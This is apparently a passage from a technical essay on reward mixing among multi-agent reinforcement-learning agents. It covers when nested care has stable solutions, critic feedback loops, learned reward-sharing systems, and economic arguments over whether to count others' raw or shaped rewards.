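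In larger groups with hostile weights, a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that every agent puts a positive weight on its own raw reward. Suppose agents 1 and 2 care about each other with a weight of 1.2. Agent 1 also cares about agent 3 with a weight of 1.2, but agent 3 is hostile to agent 1, with a weight of −1.2. The friendly and hostile loops cancel, so the spectral radius is 0 and care dies out after two steps. But when agent 3 eats an apple for a raw reward of 1, agent 1's shaped reward rises by 1.2, which lowers agent 3's by 1.44. Agent 3's effective weight on its own raw reward is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so it would learn to avoid apples.

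Agents 1 and 2 cause the problem because their weights multiply to 1.44. Only agent 3's hostility keeps their rewards from growing without bound. To exclude such cases, Ray and Vohra require sensible answers in the whole group and in every subgroup, with the shaped rewards of agents outside the subgroup held fixed. Without negative weights, the extra check is unnecessary, because removing agents can't raise the spectral radius.

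A simpler sufficient condition is that the absolute values of each agent's weights on the others add up to less than 1. Every subgroup then has one finite answer, and no agent ends up working against its own raw reward. Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *The pursuit of happiness*, impose this limit on a population whose members adjust their weights whenever doing so makes them happier. Caring about others, or hating them, reduces how much happiness a person gets from their own payoff. In this model, people tend to care more about those who are happier than they are, and the well-off tend to become selfish. Spite appears only if someone's baseline happiness, before any payoff, is negative.

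### Adding one agent too many

The number of agents can determine whether nested care has one finite answer, even when the weights between agents are modest. In the earlier example, each agent adds 0.3 times every other agent's shaped reward to its own raw reward. If everyone's shaped reward rises by 1, the next round of care raises each agent's shaped reward by 0.3 for every other agent, so the spectral radius is 0.3 times the number of other agents.

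| Agents | Spectral radius | Effective weight on own reward | Effective weight on each other reward | Shaped reward if every raw reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.08 | 2.31 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.38 | −1.15 | −5 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.48 | −0.29 | −1.25 |

With four agents, each agent weights every other agent's reward at 0.75 times its own, as found earlier, and the equations amplify equal rewards tenfold. Adding a fifth agent raises the spectral radius to 1.2 and makes all the effective weights negative. With seven agents, as in Melting Pot's Clean Up, the problem is harder to notice. Each agent's weight on its own reward is positive again, but its weights on the others' rewards are negative, so a design meant to produce care would train spiteful agents that otherwise seem to behave normally.

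A program that recomputes rewards in rounds would fail differently, because the rewards would keep growing. With five agents and raw rewards of 1, the shaped rewards go from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and pass 30 by the tenth round, while solving the equations gives −5. Comparing the two results takes little compute and can catch the error.

The weights around any single loop multiply to 0.09 at most, but five agents form so many loops that their combined effect outweighs the shrinkage around each one. Checking agents two at a time would therefore miss the problem.

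Designs just inside the limit can cause problems too. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.33 in the group of four increases the amplification from 10 to 100. Convergence is also slow, taking 44 rounds to reduce the error to 1 per cent at a spectral radius of 0.9.

The useful range of weights can be narrow. Willis and colleagues estimate that seven agents in Clean Up need ratios between 0.4 and 0.5, which a raw mixer could use directly as weights. Under nested mixing, weights between 0.133 and 0.143 produce those ratios, and at 0.167 the equations no longer have one finite solution.

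### Averages and the convex form

If each agent adds a times the *average* of the others' shaped rewards, the spectral radius no longer depends on group size and is always a. With a = 0.3, the equations multiply equal rewards by 1.43 in both a pair and a group of a hundred. The combined weight of the others' raw rewards still rises slightly as the group grows, from 0.3 times the weight of the agent's own in a pair to 0.4 times in a group of seven, but it never passes 0.43 times.

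The convex form is safer still because it keeps every shaped reward between the lowest and highest raw rewards. This holds for any group size and any pattern of non-negative weights, as long as every α is below 1. Each agent's shaped reward is a weighted average of its own raw reward and the others' shaped rewards. For the agent with the highest shaped reward, none of the others' shaped rewards is higher than its own, so its raw reward must be at least as high as its shaped reward, or the average would come out lower. No shaped reward can therefore exceed the highest raw reward, and by the same argument none can fall below the lowest.

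If every α equals 1, the shaped rewards are indeterminate, as they were for two agents. They have a single finite solution if at least one agent keeps some weight on its own raw reward and every other agent cares about that agent, directly or through others. If two agents with α = 1 care only about each other, their rewards remain indeterminate whatever the rest of the group does.

The projection formula for social value orientation falls in between. It weights an agent's own reward by the cosine of the agent's angle, and the average of the others' shaped rewards by the sine. If all agents share the same angle, there is one finite answer at any angle from 0 up to, but not including, 90 degrees. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the two weights add up to more than 1, so shaped rewards can leave the range of the raw ones. If all agents receive the same raw reward, the shaped reward is 2.4 times as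 large at 45 degrees and 11.4 times as large at 80 degrees.

### When every equilibrium is efficient

Ray and Vohra's main result links these conditions to Pareto optimality. They prove that every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal in what they call games of love and hate, where agents may care about each other, hate each other or mix the two. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto optimal, since both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

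A game belongs to this class if it meets the following requirements. Each agent's shaped reward must depend only on its own action and the others' shaped rewards, and must not jump when those rewards change slightly. Every combination of actions must have exactly one solution, and a round of care must shrink very large rewards. These last two requirements must also hold in every subgroup when the rewards of agents outside it are held fixed.

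Under linear care, each agent does best by maximizing its own raw reward, because its action affects nobody else's raw reward and its effective weight on its own is positive. In equilibrium, every agent's raw reward is therefore as high as it can be. Suppose another outcome raised at least one agent's shaped reward and lowered none. Take the agent whose shaped reward rose the most. If the absolute values of its weights on the others sum to less than 1, changes in their shaped rewards can explain only part of its gain. The rest must come from an increase in its own raw reward, which was already at its maximum, so no such outcome exists.

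The general proof starts from a similar fact, that an agent gains from changing its action exactly when it would gain if everyone else's shaped reward stayed the same. With two agents, Ray and Vohra then suppose that another pair of actions is better for both, and plot each agent's shaped reward under those actions as a function of the other's. The two curves cross at the better outcome. Because neither agent wants to switch on its own, and because very large rewards shrink, the curves must cross again, which would give one pair of actions two solutions. The requirements forbid this. For larger groups, the proof removes agents a few at a time until one is left, so it needs sensible answers in every subgroup.

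When all the agents care about one another and none is hostile, a single combination of shaped rewards is best for everyone, and every equilibrium reaches it. Coordination failures like the one in the stag hunt therefore cannot happen in such a game.

Heifetz and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth formulas under a weaker condition, which is that whenever all the agents misjudge one another's rewards, at least one agent's recomputed reward must not reinforce the mistake. For an additive pair, this means only that a_1·a_2 is below 1, so the result covers the weights of 2 and −2, for which repeated rounds of recomputing never settle. They also find that, in equilibrium, small changes in the others' actions don't alter an agent's best action. With linear care, this follows because each agent maximises its own raw reward.

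### Why the theorem does not help learning agents

Under linear care, the agents in Ray and Vohra's theorem do exactly what selfish agents would do, because no agent's action affects another's raw reward. This is like robots working in separate rooms, where there is no social dilemma to solve. But in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, one agent's actions change how much the others can eat.

A shared limit on resources is enough to make the result fail. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, adapted from Bergstrom, Romeo and Juliet each start with one portion of spaghetti and can trade it for money. Romeo gives Juliet's happiness a weight of 2, and Juliet gives his a weight of 0.25. The equations have one finite solution, with the intended signs. At the market price each keeps one portion, and their shaped rewards are 6 and 2.5. If Romeo ate about 0.3 of a portion and Juliet about 1.7, their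 rewards would both rise, to about 6.3 and 2.9. The market doesn't produce this split because each of them buys spaghetti only for themselves.

The prisoner's dilemma fails in the same way. If both agents use nested mixing in the convex form with α = 0.2, the spectral radius is 0.2, and each agent ends up with a weight of 0.83 on its own raw reward and 0.17 on the other's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
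|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3 | 0.83 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4.17 | 1 |

These are the rewards agent 1 trains on, and agent 2's are the same with the roles swapped. With α below 1/4, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so both get 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating, even though the equations have one finite solution. The theorem doesn't apply because agent 1's raw reward depends directly on agent 2's action, not only on how well agent 2 fares.

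It might seem possible to bring the game under the theorem by rewriting it. Ray and Vohra show that in almost any game, one can write each agent's reward as a function of its own action and the other agents' rewards. For the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with selfish agents, one such version is

u_1 = 7.5 − 1.5·u_2 if agent 1 cooperates, and u_1 = 5 − 4·u_2 if it defects,

with the same formulas for agent 2. Solving them gives the correct rewards in all four cells. But the formulas describe two agents that hate each other intensely. When both cooperate, the weights multiply to 2.25, and when both defect, they multiply to 16, so any small error grows with every round. Ray and Vohra prove that this is unavoidable: whenever a game has an equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal, every version of this kind breaks at least one of their requirements.

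A designer therefore has to check separately that the shaped rewards are well defined and that the agents care enough to cooperate. In this prisoner's dilemma, the shaped rewards of nested agents with α = 0.7 also have one finite answer, and the agents always cooperate.

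## Nested care while agents are learning

A designer can compute all the nested rewards at once with an equation solver, but learning agents are more likely to update them step by step. At each step, an agent reads the others' latest shaped rewards, adds a share of them to its own raw reward, and makes the result available for the next step. Published work on reward mixing doesn't appear to include conditions under which this process is stable, so the short derivations that follow are original.

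### Passing on the last shaped reward

Let r(t) and u(t) be the lists of raw and shaped rewards at step t. In the additive form, with a delay of one step,

u(t) = r(t) + A·u(t−1).

Replacing u(t−1) by the same rule, then u(t−2), and so on back to the start of the episode gives

u(t) = r(t) + A·r(t−1) + A²·r(t−2) + …

An apple therefore adds to its eater's shaped reward immediately, to the shaped rewards of agents that care about the eater one step later, and to the eater's again one step after that. If the spectral radius of A is below 1, these delayed effects fade and the shaped rewards stay bounded. If it is 1 or more and no weight is negative, steady positive rewards can make the shaped rewards grow without limit.

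The earlier group of five agents with weights of 0.3 has a spectral radius of 1.2, so its shaped rewards (1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on) now grow within a single episode. After about 83 steps, they are so large that the reward for one more apple can't be reliably added in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They overflow before step 480, well before the end of a Clean Up episode, which often lasts 1,000 steps.

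The delay also means that a reward earned on the last step of an episode reaches no other agent. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one step, so nested agents with this delay would train on their raw rewards alone and defect, whatever their weights.

### What discounting changes

To find the discounted return that agents maximise, multiply the rule above by γ^t and add up all the steps. Write R for the discounted total of the raw rewards and U for that of the shaped rewards. Each shaped reward on the right-hand side arrives one step late, so its total is γ·U:

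U = R + γ·A·U, which gives U = (I − γ·A)⁻¹·R.

This is the earlier solution with every weight multiplied by γ. If no weights are negative, the return is finite whenever γ times the spectral radius is below 1, a weaker condition than before. At γ = 0.99, the radius can be up to about 1.01. The five agents above would need a γ below 0.83.

A critic may be unable to learn a shaped return even when it is finite. With γ = 0.8 and a radius of 1.2, steady raw rewards of 1 have a return of 5 and a shaped return of 125. But the shaped reward keeps growing by about a fifth per step, so the same view of the orchard is worth far more late in an episode than early on. Without the time step as an input, the critic has no single value to learn for that view. In practice, the radius should stay below 1.

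Discounting also weakens care. In an additive pair whose signals take d steps to arrive, it lowers the ratio of the other's weight to the agent's own from a to γ^d·a. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a weight of 0.7 is just above the threshold of 2/3. In a repeated version with γ = 0.99, a delay of five steps lowers the ratio to 0.666, just below the threshold, so defecting on a partner that always cooperates becomes worthwhile again.

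### Adding another agent's critic value

An agent can look further ahead by adding its partner's critic value, so that it cares about what the partner is going to earn:

u_1 = r_1 + w·V_2, and the same for agent 2 with the numbers swapped.

If each critic learns from shaped reward, this creates a much stronger loop. A steady shaped reward of u has a value of u + γ·u + γ²·u + … = u/(1−γ), or 100u at γ = 0.99. Substituting this for V_2 gives

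u_1 = r_1 + (w/(1−γ))·u_2.

This is ordinary nested mixing with w/(1−γ) in place of a. For two agents with the same weight, w must stay below 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If five agents each add up the values of the other four, w must stay below 0.0025 at the same γ.

The limit is so low because a value already includes all future rewards, and the agent adds it again at every step. The reward for an apple that agent 2 will eat in 99 steps is part of V_2 now and at each step until then, so agent 1 counts it 100 times. Even after discounting, it counts about 37 times as much as the reward for an apple eaten at once. This distortion arises without a loop, even if agent 2 is selfish, and it gives agent 1 a reason to prefer that agent 2 eat later.

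A runaway loop can look like normal learning at first. Suppose both agents always get a raw reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and each update moves a critic's estimate V a tenth of the way to its target, 1 + w·V + 0.99·V. The change per update is

0.1·(1 + (w − 0.01)·V),

so the estimate settles if w is below 0.01 and grows forever if it isn't.

| Updates | No look-ahead | w = 0.005 | w = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
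| 700 | 50 | 59 | 101 |
| 2,000 | 86 | 126 | 638 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 2.2 million |

After 700 updates, the runaway critic's estimate is close to 100, the correct value for a selfish agent. A designer who checked it only then would probably think it was working.

A safer signal is the partner's surprise, which is how much better a step went than its critic predicted: u_2 + γ·(next value) − (current value). When the discounted surprises are summed over time, the later values cancel as in potential-based shaping, leaving agent 2's return minus its starting value. Each apple then counts only once, and the weight has to meet the ordinary limit instead of 0.01.

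In *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (2020), Hostallero, Kim and colleagues had agents signal to one another how they valued what had just happened, and these signals gradually reshaped the agents' rewards. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Yi, Li and colleagues object that these signals rely on surprise, which rarely shrinks to zero in deep reinforcement learning and so keeps biasing what agents optimise.

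### Does the look-ahead in published agents run away?

Mohamed and colleagues add a look-ahead to the reward that has this kind of loop. Each agent's shaped reward includes a value from its own critic, and the critic then learns from that reward.

But they scale the value down first, multiplying it by (1−γ)/(1−γλ), where λ sets how slowly the running totals of past rewards fade. For benevolent agents with a weight of α on the others' average outcome, and steady, equal rewards, the look-ahead adds

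α·γ·(1−γ)/(1−γλ) · u/(1−γ) = α·γ/(1−γλ) · u.

The factor of 1−γ cancels, so the weight α must stay below (1−γλ)/γ rather than 0.01. At γ = 0.99, which these agents use, this limit is 1.01 if λ is 0, about 0.11 if λ is 0.9, and 0.02 if λ is 0.99. The paper doesn't appear to report λ, so it is unclear how close the agents came to the limit. The end of an episode doesn't break the loop in Clean Up, because training adds the value of the last observation when time runs out.

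For inequity-averse agents, guilt and envy have opposite effects. Guilt lowers the reward for being ahead, so the critic assigns that position a lower value and the estimated gap narrows. Envy lowers the reward for being behind, which widens the gap. In Clean Up with seven agents, tuning produced a weight of 0.1 for guilt and 0.003 for envy, so the loop there probably dampened differences more than it amplified them.

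The published results don't show that the loop caused any failure. For example, Mohamed and colleagues attribute the collapse on a partly visible map to the critic having to evaluate unfamiliar views.

The Commons Harvest results are more suggestive. Among benevolent agents with the look-ahead, tuning selected the smallest available weight, and agents with larger weights stopped harvesting. A runaway loop could cause this, but so could counting the same future apples at every step. The second explanation also fits Clean Up, where benevolent agents ended up with about 300 fewer apples when they used the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues attribute that drop to the look-ahead rewarding an agent for a benefit that the others have not yet received.

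One of their controls uses a critic trained on raw returns, but only in the update version. The main critic in that version already learns from raw reward, unless the agents also keep a record of past episodes. A better test would use the reward version, with a second critic trained on raw reward for the look-ahead. Logging the critic's estimates would also help, because the reported returns are raw and wouldn't show whether the shaped reward was growing out of control.

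### Ways to keep the signal bounded

Clipping is the easiest remedy, but as in the earlier example, the rewards can get stuck at the limit. Suppose the five agents with a radius of 1.2 clip their shaped rewards to between −10 and 10. With raw rewards of 1, they reach the upper limit at the seventh step. If the orchard then dies and every raw reward drops to 0, the next shaped reward is 0 + 1.2·10 = 12, which is clipped to 10, so the agents keep getting the maximum reward. If they clip only the part that comes from others, that part stays at 10 and only their own raw reward still varies, so they learn to be selfish.

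Normalisation also keeps the signal bounded. Before passing on its reward, each agent subtracts the recent average and divides by the recent standard deviation. But how much an apple counts then depends on how rare apples are for that agent. If we ignore any care in its reward, a partner that eats on one step in 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so each apple counts as 10. For a partner that eats on half of all steps, each apple counts as 2. As a partner gets better at finding apples, others care less about each one, even though the weights stay the same.

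Stopping after a fixed number of rounds always gives a finite reward, and without hostile weights it also keeps the intended signs. But the number of rounds then implicitly affects how much agents care, as the table shows for the same five agents.

| Rounds of care | Weight on each other reward, relative to own | Shaped reward if every raw reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 3.64 |
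| 3 | 0.55 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 32.2 |

As in the convex form, two agents can behave differently depending on where they stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, additive agents with a = 0.7 always cooperate if they stop after an odd number of rounds, but defect on a cooperator if they stop after two, four or six. Stopping also takes some bookkeeping in a running system, because agents have to send each round's contribution separately so that receivers know what to leave out.

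Smoothing means moving only a fraction η of the way to each newly computed reward. This helps when the rounds overshoot, as they do with weights of 2 and −2. With smoothing, the squared size of the error changes by a factor of (1−η)² + 4η² per round instead of 4. At η = 0.2 the factor is 0.8, so the rewards settle on the solution. But smoothing can't make the rewards settle when the agents' mutual care is too strong. At a radius of 1.2, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 1 + 0.2η, which is still above 1.

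It also spreads the partner's reward over many steps, so at η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, discounting removes half of that reward's weight. A different remedy, averaging over the other agents instead of summing, does lower the radius, to *a*.

Using raw rewards removes the loop altogether, and agents can still look ahead. Wei and colleagues compute the critic's target from everyone's discounted raw returns and never feed the critic's estimates back into the formula. They wanted to avoid judging agents by past rewards, which can mislead in games with a lot of chance. The drawback is that agents need one another's rewards.

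### Why shaped reward is a poor measure of success

Even when nested rewards are stable, a higher shaped reward doesn't mean that anyone is better off. Suppose two agents with equal weights a each get a raw reward of 1. In the additive form, each agent's shaped reward is u = 1 + a·u, so u = 1/(1−a). Raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the shaped reward from 1.11 to 10, although each agent's raw reward is still 1.

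An agent that could choose its own weight to maximise its shaped reward would exploit this. If both raw rewards are 1 and agent 2's weight stays at 0.5, agent 1's shaped reward is (1 + a_1)/(1 − 0.5·a_1), which rises from 1.16 at a_1 = 0.1 to 3.45 at 0.9. Agent 1 gains by raising its weight, even if it does nothing for its partner. If both raw rewards are −1, it gains by lowering its weight. It would therefore care more about its partner when both are doing well and less when both are doing badly. Additive raw mixing has a milder version of the problem, since r_1 + a_1·r_2 rises from 1.1 to 1.9 over the same range when both raw rewards are 1.

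The convex form prevents inflation when raw rewards are equal, but it still gives agents the wrong incentive when raw rewards differ. If the raw rewards are 2 and 6, the agent with 2 maximizes its shaped reward by setting α = 1, and the agent with 6 does so by setting α = 0. The poorer agent would then work only for the richer one's reward, while the richer agent would give the poorer one's reward no weight. The people in Princepe and colleagues' model, who adjusted their weights to become happier, drifted in much the same direction.

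### Systems that learn how much to share

Some systems learn the weights during training instead of having a designer set them, so they have to deal with the incentive to inflate.

In Yi and colleagues' system, each agent divides its raw reward between itself and its neighbours in a network, in shares that add up to 1. Each agent has one policy that chooses the shares and another that acts in the game, and it learns the two alternately. The sharing policy is trained to raise the whole group's total reward. The rewards after sharing add up to the same total as the raw rewards, so changing the shares can raise that total only if the agents' behaviour also changes.

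Yi and colleagues tested learned sharing on a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, among other games. Two agents start on either side of a goal worth 1, and each has another goal further away on its own side. If both go for the near goal, only one gets it, so selfish learners averaged about 0.5 each, compared with a best possible return of about 1. Yi and colleagues report that learned sharing outperformed existing methods in social dilemmas and in a traffic simulation.

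In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) also have agents broadcast their raw rewards and divide them into shares that add up to 1. They present this as an advantage over earlier methods in which agents "manifest extra reward" to give to others. Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its own reward. It then tries a slightly different division for a few training steps, and if its return falls, it moves its shares in the opposite direction.

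In Clean Up, these agents earned more than selfish ones and took turns cleaning, while agents trained on the total reward always split into two cleaners and three eaters. In Coins, they approached the best possible total reward, but their weights fluctuated along the way and they swung between cooperation and defection.

Keeping the total fixed prevents inflation, but agents can still benefit at each other's expense. When rewards are negative, an agent that gives away a share of its reward passes its losses to another agent. Gemp and colleagues call this stealing and point out that the receiving agent can't refuse. They also tried letting agents choose whose losses to take on, a more altruistic arrangement, but dropped it after it made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma.

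Nested sharing could also keep the total fixed. Suppose two agents each keep half of whatever they receive, including gifts, and give the rest to the other. When agent 1 eats an apple worth 1, it keeps 1/2, agent 2 keeps 1/4, agent 1 keeps another 1/8, and so on. Agent 1 ends up with 2/3 and agent 2 with 1/3, the same weights as in the nested convex form with α = 0.5. Neither system shares this way, since both divide only raw rewards.

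*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system with no weights to learn. When an agent's step goes at least as well as its critic predicted, the agent sends its raw reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward.

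In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector sends 5. If the cooperator has an average of 0 and sends no request of its own, it replies with −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. This still holds if all the rewards are multiplied by ten, whereas a fixed incentive would have to be increased to match. Altmann and colleagues measure success by the sum of the environment's rewards.

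Their critic learns from shaped reward, so some feedback remains. But its estimates determine only whether an agent sends its reward, not how much is exchanged, so they can't inflate the signal as they can when agents add critic values directly.

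## Which reward a caring agent should count

Altmann and colleagues' agents exchange raw rewards, as do those in the two systems that learn how much to share. Ray and Vohra report an argument from the economist Paul Samuelson that gives a reason not to exchange shaped rewards instead. Samuelson defined a first-level utility for each person, which depends only on that person's own consumption, and a second-level utility, which combines everyone's first-level utilities. These correspond to raw reward and to the shaped reward of an agent that mixes in others' raw rewards. A third-level utility would combine a person's own consumption with the others' second-level utilities, and so on. Samuelson didn't pursue the higher levels because, if the process converges, everyone's utility is still a function of the first-level utilities.

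That is correct, but it doesn't determine how much weight each first-level utility should get. Raw and nested mixing assign different weights, and the choice between them depends on what caring about someone involves.

### The case for shaped rewards

If agent 1 cares about agent 2, it should want things to go well for agent 2 by agent 2's own standards. Those standards include how well the agents that agent 2 cares about are doing. Agent 2's shaped reward includes this but its raw reward doesn't, so agent 1 should count the shaped reward. Simon and colleagues make a similar argument and add that people may find it easier to say how much another person's overall well-being matters to them than how much that person's enjoyment of one particular thing does.

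An agent that counts another agent's raw reward, but not its shaped reward, can block a sacrifice that the other agent would choose to make. Suppose an action would give agent 1 a reward of 1, agent 2 a reward of −3 and agent 3 a reward of 8. Agent 2 gives agent 3's reward a weight of 0.5, so its shaped reward would be −3 + 4 = 1. Agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.5 and agent 3 none. If agent 1 is a raw mixer, it scores the action at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses, although the action would raise both its own reward and agent 2's shaped reward. If it is a nested agent, it counts agent 2's shaped reward, scores the action at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and goes ahead.

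*On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) offers a test that the raw mixer fails here. It shows that, under its definition, altruists are exactly the people who obey the Pareto principle, which means that when their own core preferences agree with the other person's preferences, they act on them. The failure requires a third party, because if two additive agents care only about each other and their weights multiply to less than 1, a raw mixer never rejects an option that raises both its own raw reward and its partner's shaped reward.

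Raw mixing is only partly paternalistic, although critics often use that term for ignoring what people want for others. Simon and colleagues reserve the term for someone who has preferences about another person's outcome and ignores what that person prefers, such as a parent who wants a child to eat spinach whether or not the child likes it. A raw mixer respects how much agent 2 likes apples and disregards only agent 2's wishes for others.

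A designer can also fix the example without nesting, by giving agent 3's reward a direct weight of 0.25 in agent 1's reward. Agent 1 then scores the action at 1.5, as the nested agent does. But the designer has to know that agent 2 cares about agent 3, and has to change the weight if agent 2 stops caring.

### The case for raw rewards

The opposing argument begins with fairness, which requires that each agent's good count once, however many others care about it. Suppose agent 1 gives equal weight to the shaped rewards of four other agents. Two of the four each give a weight of 0.5 to the third agent's reward, and none of the others in the group gives any weight to the fourth's. Agent 1 then weights the third agent's raw reward twice as heavily as the fourth's, so it would give the last apple to the third agent even if both were equally hungry.

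One argument for shaped rewards is that feeding the popular agent also pleases its two friends, so more agents get what they want. But the other agent's lack of friends doesn't make it less hungry. The choice depends on whether the designer wants to satisfy as many wishes as possible, which favors shaped rewards, or to divide benefits fairly, which favors raw rewards.

Nesting also passes agent 2's hostility on to agent 1. If caring about agent 2 means wanting whatever agent 2 wants, as the argument for nesting holds, then agent 1 should also want harm to agent 2's enemies when agent 2 wants it. Anyone who defends nesting but excludes such wishes has to explain why agent 1 may disregard agent 2's wishes about its enemies but not about its friends.

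Another objection is that agents can gain influence by overstating their concerns. Suppose a program allocates resources to maximise the sum of the shaped rewards that Ann and Dan report. Dan cares only about himself, and Ann gives her brother Bob's reward a weight of 0.5. The program therefore maximises

r_Ann + r_Dan + 0.5·r_Bob.

If Ann claims a weight of 2, Bob's reward counts twice as much as Dan's, and the weight on Ann's own reward doesn't change. In the convex form, Ann would lower the weight on her own reward by claiming to care more about Bob, so someone who wants more for themselves has a reason to pretend to be selfish.

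Counting raw rewards makes claims about care irrelevant, but people can exaggerate their raw rewards too. Ann could say that an apple is worth 10 to her, for example. The objection therefore favours raw rewards mainly when something other than the agent, such as a simulator, measures them.

The same is true of Dziewulski and Woźny's objection to putting one person's utility inside another's. Many utility scales describe the same preferences, and the choice of scale can change what the altruist does. In a simulator, the environment fixes the scale of raw rewards, but the scale of a shaped reward also depends on how the designer wrote the formula for care.

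### Adding up private values

Economists face the same choice when they decide whether a public project is worth its cost. They can count only what each person would pay for their own benefit, or also include what each would pay for others to benefit. The difference can be large. In a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

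Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that private values are the right ones to add up if people's concern for others respects those others' private preferences. A 2004 draft of the paper gives the example of Alice and Bob, who could pay an extra $250 a month for a larger apartment with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each values their own room at $100 and would pay $50 for the other to have theirs. Their private values total $200, so the apartment isn't worth the extra rent, but including the altruistic values raises the total to $300 and makes it appear worthwhile.

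If they take the apartment and split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25 privately and also minds the other's loss, so both regret the move. The $300 total is misleading because it counts the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not the displeasure each feels at the other's rent. When both are counted, the benefits are still $300 but the costs are $375, so the apartment is not worth the extra rent, just as with private values alone.

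Reward mixing accounts for what an agent loses by helping others, as long as the agent's raw reward includes that loss. In Clean Up, for example, a cleaner's raw reward is lower because it misses apples while cleaning. If cleaning also wore out a robot's motors and its reward didn't include the wear, the other agents would count the benefits of its work but not the wear.

Bergstrom proves that if a project's private values add up to more than its cost, it can be paid for in a way that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, even counting their care for one another. This also holds for nested care if nobody is hostile and the equations have a sensible solution, because then no shaped reward falls unless some raw reward does. Raw and nested mixers can therefore disagree only about changes that lower somebody's raw reward.

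The reverse doesn't hold, because a project can fail the private test and still please everyone. Suppose a project costs Bob 5 and gives Alice 4, and Bob weights Alice's private value by 1.5 while Alice weights his by 0.5. Bob scores it at −5 + 6 = 1 and Alice at 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so both want it, although the private total falls by 1. But both would prefer that Bob gave Alice the 5 instead. Bergstrom therefore looks at situations where no such gift could make everyone better off. In those situations, if people's preferences and the project's costs also have the smooth, curved shapes that economists usually assume, private values correctly show whether to provide slightly more or less of a public good.

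Learning agents often can't give each other things. In Clean Up, an agent that wants another to have an apple can only leave it on the tree. A designer who adds up raw rewards may then reject a change that all the agents want, even though no available transfer would achieve the same end with a smaller loss of reward.

The economist Michael Hanemann objects that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. The apartment example doesn't refute this, because altruistic values give the right answer there once the costs are treated the same way. It is also hard to say which values are private. Many people would pay to protect whooping cranes they never expect to see, and it is unclear whether they value the cranes as part of their own good or out of concern for the birds. In a simulated game, the designer draws this line by writing the reward function, but people have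 no such function.

### Generous partners

In the convex form, an agent that counts shaped rewards gives less weight to a generous partner's raw reward than to a selfish partner's. If α_1 = 0.5, the effective weight is 0.5 for a selfish partner (α_2 = 0) but only 0.17 for a partner with α_2 = 0.8. The agent would give up to 1 unit of its own raw reward to gain 1 for the selfish partner, but only up to 0.2 to gain 1 for the generous one.

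One defence is that the generous partner would rather agent 1 ate the apple, because its effective weights are 0.33 on its own raw reward and 0.67 on agent 1's. But the group still gives the most to the agent that cares least about the others. If the designer then copies the agents with the highest raw rewards into the next round of training, the generous ones will tend to disappear.

The additive form avoids the penalty between two agents. An agent with a_1 = 0.5 treats a partner with a_2 = 1.5 the same as a selfish one. However, the additive form can't handle every pair of agents that the convex form can. Convex weights of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to additive weights of 1 and 4. Their product is 4, which exceeds the limit of 1, so nested care between the two agents would have no sensible answer.

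The penalty can also return when a program maximises the sum of people's shaped rewards. If Ann gives Bob's reward a weight of 0.5 and Bob cares only about himself, their shaped rewards add up to r_Ann + 1.5·r_Bob. The program then favours Bob, even though both people use the additive form. If Bob also gave Ann's reward a weight of 0.5, the program would weight their rewards equally.

### When everyone defers to everyone else

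In *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, Bell and Keeney (2009) describe Joan and Dan choosing between a Brazilian, a French and a Thai restaurant. Each wants to please the other, and each guesses that the other would like the French one best. Joan suggests it, Dan assumes that she prefers it and agrees, and over dinner they discover that both would have preferred Thai.

Joan and Dan guessed wrong, and neither found out because neither said what they personally wanted. Bell and Keeney recommend keeping personal and altruistic preferences apart. According to Simon and colleagues, Bell and Keeney would let a person's altruistic utility include only other people's personal values. Keeping the two kinds of preference apart is useful even when double counting does no harm, because people who report only what they want after taking each other into account may never discover that they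 both like Thai food.

If every agent in the convex form has α = 1, nested care leaves the shaped rewards undetermined, because no agent puts any weight on its own raw reward. One slightly selfish agent is enough to determine them, but the whole group then optimizes only that agent's reward. Suppose four of five agents have α = 1, the fifth has α = 0.9, and each mixes in the average of the others' shaped rewards. All five shaped rewards then equal the fifth agent's raw reward, even though the fifth agent gives that reward a weight of only 0.1.

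Raw mixing gives selfless agents a definite goal, because each trains on the others' raw rewards, but that goal can still be a bad one. In Clean Up, agents can't feed one another, and an apple rewards only the agent that eats it. Five agents that ignored their own rewards would have a reason to clean the river but none to eat, so a clean river could produce apples that nobody eats. The additive form prevents both problems because every agent keeps its own reward at full weight.

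### An assistant for someone who cares about others

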